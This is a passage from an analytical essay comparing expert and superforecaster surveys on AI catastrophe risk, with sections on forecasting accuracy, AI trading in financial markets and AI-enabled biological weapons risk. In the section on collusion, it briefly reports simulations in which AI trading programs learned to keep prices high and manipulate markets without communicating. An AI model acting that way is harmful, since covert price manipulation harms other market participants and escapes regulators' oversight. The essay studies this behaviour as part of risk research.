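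Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. Raters still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the 24 risks: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters and is surprisingly level with those for weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and they warn readers not to infer it from the estimates for individual risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the combined chance would be 85%. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different headings, it could be as low as 22%, roughly the figure for the most likely single risk.

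The team used 10% only as a threshold for counting risks. The trade publication CFO Dive reported it as the odds that rogue or weaponised AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, but the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks were about twice that under business as usual.

All the experts also saw the full list of risks and chose up to three that concerned them most for the same five-year period. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth here but twentieth by severity. As with the concern ratings, the experts may have been thinking of harms they see often or harms that the severity scale captures badly.

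### What three rounds of answers can fix

In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. Before the revision rounds in October and November, they saw charts of the group's ratings, other experts' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. An AI wrote at least some of the summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The procedure helps most when people disagree because they interpreted a question differently or hadn't thought of an argument. One participant gave competition between AI developers a worse rating after reading comments that traced severe accidents to cutting corners on safety. Anonymity also means a famous professor's comment carries no more weight than anyone else's.

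Experts can agree and still be wrong, though. If most of the group shares a mistaken assumption, seeing dozens of colleagues repeat it may make an expert more confident in it. The survey software also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day, the experts learned nothing between rounds about whether their forecasts were right.

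Even after three rounds, the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The published percentages are averages, so a minority with very high estimates can pull them up. In the 2023 ESPAI, for example, Grace and colleagues reported a mean probability of 9% for an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, but a median of 5%.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The Delphi threshold groups very unequal events together. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $10 million when it weighs new safety rules. At that rate, preventing a million deaths is worth more than $10 trillion, about a hundred times the study's dollar threshold. A wave of fraud, a long failure at a major cloud provider or a sharp fall in share prices could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

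Some events above the dollar limit might not be bad on balance. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year losing their jobs for one year would count as a catastrophe under the study's definition, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The example depends on this participant's reading of the question, in which experts count losses without subtracting gains.

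It was also unclear whether the losses had to come from a single event. One comment put the "catastrophic threshold" for scams at $20 billion per year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, several more years of ordinary crime would be enough to count as a catastrophe. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Not all of those losses depended on AI, but the total is close to the $20 billion threshold.

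Other experts may have had a much larger loss in mind. The severity scale describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse" but sets the threshold at $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Someone who went by the description would give a far lower probability than someone who went by the number. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after test participants found that too low. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, and one participant asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

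The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers expensive cyberattacks and intangible harms as well as a million deaths, and nobody can say how much of it is for the deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. Its members answer a new set of questions roughly once a month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the 277 experts who took part in August and September 2025 as 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so LEAP's "experts" differ from the published AI researchers in ESPAI.

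The same wave included 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. All three groups answer the same questions, and the institute usually compares their medians, which a few extreme answers hardly affect.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also track how individuals change their minds. ESPAI contacts a new set of authors each time, so a shift in its results could come partly from who replied. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than one level.

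In a survey on major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

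The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that if such an event ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by each group's median probability that the event ever happens gives a rough chance by 2031 of 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone. Both studies used the same dollar threshold, and the Delphi threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Almost any single event that passes the Delphi thresholds for deaths or money would also pass LEAP's, so LEAP's figure should be larger. Several differences could explain why it isn't. The Delphi experts could count intangible harms, and some added up losses across years. Their figures are means, not medians. They were also specialists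 in the risks they rated, and some had nominated themselves for the study.

LEAP also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years because of AI. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. (An earlier LEAP question about such scenarios drew criticism over how it was put, and the institute revised its report.) These are the median experts' answers:

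| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the estimate of 1% by 2030 is a small fraction of the Delphi figures. The threshold is 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, and financial losses don't count towards it. Saeri and colleagues also note that earlier forecasting tournaments with a threshold of this size produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

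The experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of almost every route to disaster, so it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the remaining dangers were substantial on their own.

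### How good experts are at predicting AI

Nobody can score forecasts about 2030 yet, so the next best test is how well experts have predicted what AI can do. Some unusually clear cases come from mathematics.

In 2023, ESPAI respondents estimated when three mathematical tasks would be feasible for AI. Their combined forecast was at least a 50% chance by 2033 that AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a university contest whose problems have known solutions. The chance that AI could routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals reached 50% between 2033 and 2047. The chance that it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input reached 50% after 2047.

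In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. AI had solved long-standing open problems more than twenty years before the date by which ESPAI respondents gave it a 50% chance of doing so. The middle task is harder to judge because it also requires AI to choose the theorems itself, and to do so routinely.

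A forecast that gives even odds only after 2047 still leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early success doesn't refute it. But the forecast conflicted from the start with respondents' expectation of HLMI in 2047. HLMI by definition includes mathematical research, so it makes little sense to expect the solution of an open problem later than HLMI. This inconsistency suggests that the dates were never very reliable, although no individual necessarily held both views, since most questions went to only some respondents.

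LEAP's experts made a closer forecast two years later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts were right to think it more likely than not, but they had allowed fifteen years for it and it happened little more than a year after the survey.

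Benjamin Todd scored a much wider set of predictions, 18 months of AI forecasts, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

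Todd's ranking is the opposite of the earlier finding in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where AI experts underestimated progress by more than professional forecasters did. Neither group has been reliably more accurate, so it would be a mistake to choose between their forecasts of catastrophe based on these results alone.

One-year forecasts have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with results at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7%. They were less accurate on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, which tests hacking, the skill with the most obvious potential for harm. They expected 62%, and AI scored 82%.

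Forecasts with short deadlines can be inaccurate too. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Why errors about pace may not carry over to harm

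Experts who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers. LEAP has separate estimates for each scenario of AI progress, so experts who were wrong about the speed of progress can keep those estimates and give more weight to the rapid scenario. At most, this would raise the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe on the 10% scale by 2050 from 1% to 5%. That is a large increase, but still far from a prediction that catastrophe is likely.

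The estimates within each scenario could also be wrong, and we can't tell from a poor record on mathematics whether they are too high or too low. A model can solve a math problem as soon as it is capable enough, but for its capability to cause mass deaths, someone has to misuse it or deploy it carelessly, and the people and systems that should prevent the damage have to fail. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Others thought faster progress would leave too little time to adapt.

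Governments can also move faster than experts expect. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order came close to meeting the terms of the question but did not, because Anthropic had already released the models.

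Experts on a particular danger may overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than superforecasters did. The same person could easily underestimate how soon AI will gain new capabilities while overestimating how much harm people will do with them.

Forecasters also get much less practice predicting catastrophes than predicting AI test results. New test results come out every few months, so forecasters can see where they went wrong and adjust. Catastrophes are rare, and most of the ones in these surveys have never happened.

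Cybercrime is an exception, because the FBI publishes a figure for reported losses every year. LEAP's experts expected that figure to reach $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, they expected $46 billion and $70 billion. The 2031 forecast is only about 50% higher in the rapid scenario, although the AI in the two scenarios is vastly different. The 2026 figure will be one of the first chances to check the panel's forecasts of harm, though it also depends on how many victims report their losses and on crimes that don't involve AI.

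## What surveys say about algorithms in financial markets

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of trading programs amplifying one another's moves. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began with E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt.

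1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44, these firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings.
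3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the market hadn't yet absorbed its earlier sales.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs traded contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. By 2:45:28, the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. The exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

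The fund's program in effect treated high volume as a sign of willing buyers, but much of that volume came from other programs selling the same contracts. The fund sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 in an earlier large sale had taken it more than five hours.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs were set to pause when prices moved sharply. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000. Most shares had recovered by about 3 p.m.

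In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing fake orders. But his orders don't explain why the fund's program sped up or why so many others withdrew.

None of this required AI, but learning programs could add to the danger if many of them draw the same conclusion from the same news. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this possibility in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee found that AI agents, which act with little supervision, could amplify price swings even if each worked as intended. It considers their use in the most important financial functions to be limited so far.

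Regulators call this "herding". It differs slightly from what happened in 2010 because the programs sell together without having to react to one another, though other programs will react once the price drops. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is testing whether herding could worsen a sell-off. The Bank is also studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a separate project with the Bank for International Settlements.

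### Collusion and borrowing

Programs can also learn to keep prices high together. Suppose two programs are selling the same share. If one undercut the other to win business, the other would respond and both would earn less. After thousands of rounds of trial and error, both may settle on keeping the price high. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report on a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating.

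*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall warned of both crashes and collusion. A crash is visible within seconds and can be interrupted by a trading halt, but a halt does nothing about collusion, which can occur in a calm market where everyone else pays slightly too much. A survey question about "AI and market manipulation" would therefore be a poor measure of how much respondents fear crashes.

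Heavy borrowing for AI investment would endanger markets even without trading algorithms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. If AI companies earn less than investors expect, their share prices may fall and their lenders may lose money. Trading algorithms could then make the fall steeper.

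### What AI experts' ratings cover

Survey teams have rarely asked AI researchers about any of these dangers. The Delphi study comes closest, with its ratings of economic sectors and its item on multi-agent risks.

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each of 24 risks, from 1 (not vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). The experts rated finance and insurance among the three most vulnerable sectors overall, along with information and national security. Information and national security had median ratings of 4 to 5 for the risks that threatened them most, and finance had similarly high ratings for fraud and scams, security flaws in AI systems and failures of AI safety. Sectors that use less AI, such as hotels and farming, mostly had medians of 2 or 3.

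One participant attributed the ratings for finance to "direct attack vectors (fraud, market manipulation)" and to trouble with regulators when AI systems fail. The Flash Crash did not require an attack or a malfunction, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much participants worry about interacting algorithms. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence data collection or analysis.

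The item on multi-agent risks is a better match. The AI Risk Repository, the source of the study's list, defines these risks broadly enough to include collusion and failures that spread from one system to another. Multi-agent risks were not among the top five by severity, so their average score was at most 3.44 out of 5. They were also outside the top five concerns, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose them as one of their three main worries. Their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was at least 5%, as it was for every risk on the list.

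These figures cover AI agents of every kind, including military ones, so the share that concerns markets could be tiny. The study's $100 billion threshold is also hard to apply to markets. US shares are worth more than $50 trillion, so a 1% fall erases over $500 billion on paper. An expert who counted paper losses would consider "catastrophic" days in the markets almost routine, while one who counted only lasting damage might exclude the Flash Crash.

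The high score for research on interacting AI systems in the 2025 *Expert Survey* is no better as a guide to concern about markets.

### What financial firms answer

Twice a year, the Bank of England asks financial firms and some large companies about threats to the UK financial system. Its *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) covers 57 firms, 66% of those invited, which replied between 19 January and 16 February. The respondents are mostly executives in charge of risk or treasury at institutions such as banks, insurers, hedge funds and pension funds.

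The Bank asked them to list, in their own words, the five risks that would have the greatest impact on the system if they materialised. It then sorted the answers into 26 categories. Respondents also ranked their five risks by likelihood, and the last column counts those in a firm's top three.

| Risk | In the top five by impact | Ranked first by impact | In the top three by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
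| Geopolitics | 95% | 46% | 84% |
| Cyberattack | 82% | 26% | 56% |
| UK economic downturn | 47% | 4% | 35% |
| Disruption of financial markets | 47% | 2% | 14% |
| Operational risk | 35% | 9% | 23% |
| AI | 32% | 2% | 14% |

No firm named AI in the first half of 2023, and 7% did in the second half. The share then rose in every round, reaching 20% in late 2025 and 32% in early 2026. The survey has few respondents, so the latest increase is from about 12 firms to 18, and only one firm put AI first.

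The Bank says the firms that named AI raised a range of concerns, and it highlights high share prices for AI companies and job losses leading to mass unemployment. The first is a risk from AI investment and the second has little to do with trading, so these firms were mostly not describing an event like the Flash Crash.

Some respondents may still have had trading programs in mind. Each answer went into just one category, so an answer such as "AI trading programs trigger a crash" could have gone under AI, market disruption or operational risk.

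The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, also survey firms on how they use AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and building societies. The firms ranked cybersecurity as the greatest potential systemic risk from AI, followed by dependence on critical outside suppliers and then "common data sets and/or models". This third risk is the closest any of these surveys of firms comes to covering herding, since programs built on the same data or model may well react to news in the same way.

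The October 2026 edition had responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 57% rated the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale as high or severe, rising to 80% for the next one to three years. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives the corresponding figures for dependence on critical suppliers as 40% and 63%.

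Relying on the same suppliers could make firms' programs more alike. It could also mean that one faulty software update gives many firms the wrong figures at once. A high rating for supplier risk doesn't show which of these a firm fears.

The same survey helps explain why firms may not feel much urgency about AI traders. Although 80% of the firms that completed the full survey use AI agents, only 2% use agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to have agents executing trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all bar AI from making trading decisions on its own, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

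These numbers are easy to misread:

- A conventional selling program like the one in 2010 would probably not count as an AI agent. Firms can truthfully report that they have no AI traders while their older programs place orders all day.
- The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but that was a share of AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The match doesn't mean that nothing changed.
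- Every firm counts equally, whether it is a small building society or a global bank. In a market crash, a handful of very large traders may matter more than all the others.

Firms are also reporting on themselves to their regulators, which may discourage them from admitting that they don't fully control a system. The Bank keeps individual answers to the Systemic Risk Survey confidential, but its own staff can see them.

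### Low concern or a missing question?

The list of items that AI researchers rated in ESPAI did not include trading programs, so their silence on the subject there doesn't show that they aren't worried about it.

Open-ended questions are a better test, and the answers suggest that respondents rarely think of finance first. Only two respondents in the TechEmergence poll mentioned it, and the London survey's table has no category for it. Some of the LEAP panelists who expected errors in critical infrastructure may have counted financial systems as infrastructure.

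A researcher who has to name one worry about AI could reasonably choose a risk with more lasting harm than a market crash. The Flash Crash was brief and killed nobody, and US exchanges have since introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

We still don't know how the same researcher would rate a market crash on a list. People in finance are a useful comparison because they know the danger best and have the most money at stake. The Bank asked firms an open question in one survey, and the AI concerns it highlighted from their answers were share prices and jobs. In another survey it included common data and models on a list, and firms ranked them third among AI's systemic risks. The surveys were more than a year apart and covered different groups of firms, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it matches the London survey, where far more people ticked misinformation on a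 list than named it unprompted.

AI researchers have therefore probably said little about trading programs mainly because surveys haven't asked about them. If a survey did, they might well express substantial concern, though probably less than about false information or cyberattacks. AI Impacts could easily add the question, because it already shows most of its questions to only some respondents. If the Bank asked financial firms the same question, the answers would also show whether AI researchers, who understand the software, worry more than people with expertise in the market.

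## What surveys say about AI and biological weapons

Survey teams have asked about biological weapons more directly than about trading programs, but they put their most precise questions to biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters. AI researchers have mostly rated items that combine biology with other threats.

### Chatbots and specialised tools

A question about AI and biological weapons can cover two threats. A chatbot could make expert knowledge easier to reach for someone with little training, and a specialised AI tool for biological research could extend what a trained person can do. Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) treat these separately in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that nobody can say confidently whether AI raises biological risk without a sound theory of how it would do so and a robust way to test that theory. Most of them are AI researchers, from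 universities such as Stanford and from the AI companies Mistral and Cohere.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, collected the views of a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers* and found no consensus about AI's likely impact. One expert thought that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, were no threat but that other AI tools might be.

Anthropic's latest models have safeguards that restrict certain biological queries. But researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments, as reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

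The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sees language models and specialised biological AI tools merging. NTI's *Risky Business* describes agents that use a language model as a "brain" and biological tools for particular tasks. A survey that asked about each kind of AI separately would therefore also need to ask about the combination.

In ESPAI, 73% of respondents considered "powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)" at least a substantial concern. The item mentions viruses only as an example and doesn't distinguish between chatbots and specialised AI tools.

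### The Delphi study's weapons category

The Delphi experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave probabilities, but for an even broader category that combined cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any of these by 2030 at 21%, or 12% with pragmatic mitigations, so nobody can tell how much of the risk they attributed to biological weapons.

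Some of the biological risk falls outside that category, under a separate item for dangerous capabilities of AI systems, which had a similar percentage. Saeri and colleagues explain that the weapons category covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, while dangerous capabilities could also cause harm by accident or because an AI system pursues the wrong goals. They acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon "plausibly belongs in both". Adding the two percentages would therefore count some disasters twice.

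### A forecast of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much narrower question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

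The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory biology. More than three-quarters had doctorates. The group is small, but its members know far more about practical biology than the machine learning researchers in ESPAI do.

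The table shows the median expert's estimates.

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. In the last row, AI companies protect their models against misuse and the law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These two measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk, whereas "pragmatic mitigations" reduced the Delphi experts' estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by less than half. The difference isn't surprising, since the biologists judged two specific measures against one danger.

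Over five years, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5%, and a risk of 1.5% a year to about 7%. Both are far below the Delphi study's 21%, even though the forecast's threshold of 100,000 deaths is a tenth of the Delphi study's and the forecast includes epidemics in which AI plays no part. I suspect the Delphi experts were mostly thinking of other weapons and of financial losses, but they may instead have been much more pessimistic about biology than the biologists were. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

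### The capability that arrived early

Most participants expected the scenario in the second row, in which AI matches the top virologists on the test, to happen only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks that by then AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another capability on its list.

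The experts' real estimate may now differ from 1.5%, because a conditional forecast includes everything that the forecaster associates with the condition. Someone who expected AI to match top virologists in the 2030s might have imagined that if this happened by early 2026, AI would also be far more capable in other respects. In addition, the test measures how well a system answers questions about laboratory problems, and a correct answer does not guarantee a successful experiment.

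Later forecasts support this caution. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 passed the milestone. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The earlier forecast came from different groups, and the new survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, also counting damage of at least $1 trillion. Still, if matching the virologists had raised the risk fivefold, the new forecast should have been much higher.

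Forecasts varied widely around that median. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. The definition included accidental releases from laboratories, so the forecast for deliberate attacks alone would have been lower.

### A trial with novices

That second survey mainly tested whether forecasters could predict the results of a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had given 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several LLMs from summer 2025. Some of the models had no biosecurity safeguards for the experiment, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

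The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, about five people in the internet-only group and four in the LLM group completed the tasks.

Familiarity with laboratory work did not lead to better forecasts. The median virologist expected 40% of the group with LLMs to succeed, the median superforecaster expected 16%, and the median biosecurity expert fell in between. Parry and colleagues caution that the forecasting groups were small and the differences between their forecasts were noisy. Still, these answers don't fit the usual view that laboratory scientists know how hard the work is and everyone else overestimates the chance of success.

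Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest given how wrong most of them had been about the trial, which suggests they didn't think the risk depended mainly on what novices can do with a chatbot.

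The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make many novices competent in a laboratory within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test specialised biological tools or people who already had training, and today's models are much more capable.

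Forecasters expected success rates to change only slowly in future trials. They predicted that 7% of novices with LLMs would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% when they were asked to suppose that half succeeded. So they considered this kind of experiment relevant to the danger, and a different result in a later trial should change their forecasts.

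### The dispute over the evidence

According to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, preliminary evaluations indicated that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but the evidence was "limited and contested". Many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated. Developers had added safeguards to their most capable models as a precaution.

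The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, leaves the dispute unresolved. It describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the risk in practice, because material barriers remain.

The main objection to treating test scores as a measure of danger is that an attacker needs more than knowledge. An attack also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and organisation, and a chatbot that explains a procedure perfectly provides none of these. If those are the real obstacles, AI could outperform virologists on written questions and leave the risk almost unchanged. The laboratory trial fits this view, though it tested only practical skill, since Active Site supplied the materials.

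The usual reply is that the other barriers may fall too. NTI reports that automated laboratories are dramatically lowering the barriers to experimentation, and expects that research may not need humans within a decade. This forecast covers biology as a whole, and most of the people who benefit will be doing legitimate work. Even so, the need for practical skill may not protect against misuse for as long as the sceptics assume.

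In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed "uplift studies" among its priorities for biological and chemical security. These studies measure how much a model increases what a would-be attacker can do. Active Site tried to measure this for novices in its trial. The inclusion of uplift studies suggests that researchers don't think existing studies have answered the question. The document also calls for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

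Evidence from real use is also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases between December and August in which people might have used its models to support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company did not consider these cases evidence of an imminent threat from its models. It was more worried about sensitive research linked to "state actors of concern", and it acknowledged that intent is hard to establish. The cases depend on a company's interpretation of its own users' behaviour, so they can't replace a controlled study.

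### National security specialists

National security practitioners are less hesitant. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of those who answered thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two to three years. Only 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so.

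These percentages come from an optional section that only 25 people answered, most of them specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the combined 70% is about 17 people. Bettelheim and Owens attributed the figure to "more than 100 national security experts", which makes it seem much more reliable than it is.

In the same small group, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the problem of biology research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and 41% were as concerned about chemistry research. About half (52%) thought AI favoured attackers over defenders, 24% saw a rough balance and 12% thought it favoured defenders.

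In their written answers, most respondents accepted that AI can already help design pathogens, but they disagreed about how much this matters. Some found it alarming in itself, while others insisted that physical production and planning were still the bottleneck. They also disagreed about whether small groups or governments were the greater threat. The trial with novices is much less reassuring if the danger comes from governments, because a state can hire trained biologists.

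Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project. The three surveys are not fully independent of one another. Two of this survey's four authors worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, and Tkeshelashvili is a co-author of the Delphi study, many of whose authors took part as experts.

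Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by how much the respondents agreed. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). That is one adviser's impression from conversations, but it matches the 200-fold range among the forecasters.

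### The open letter of June 2026

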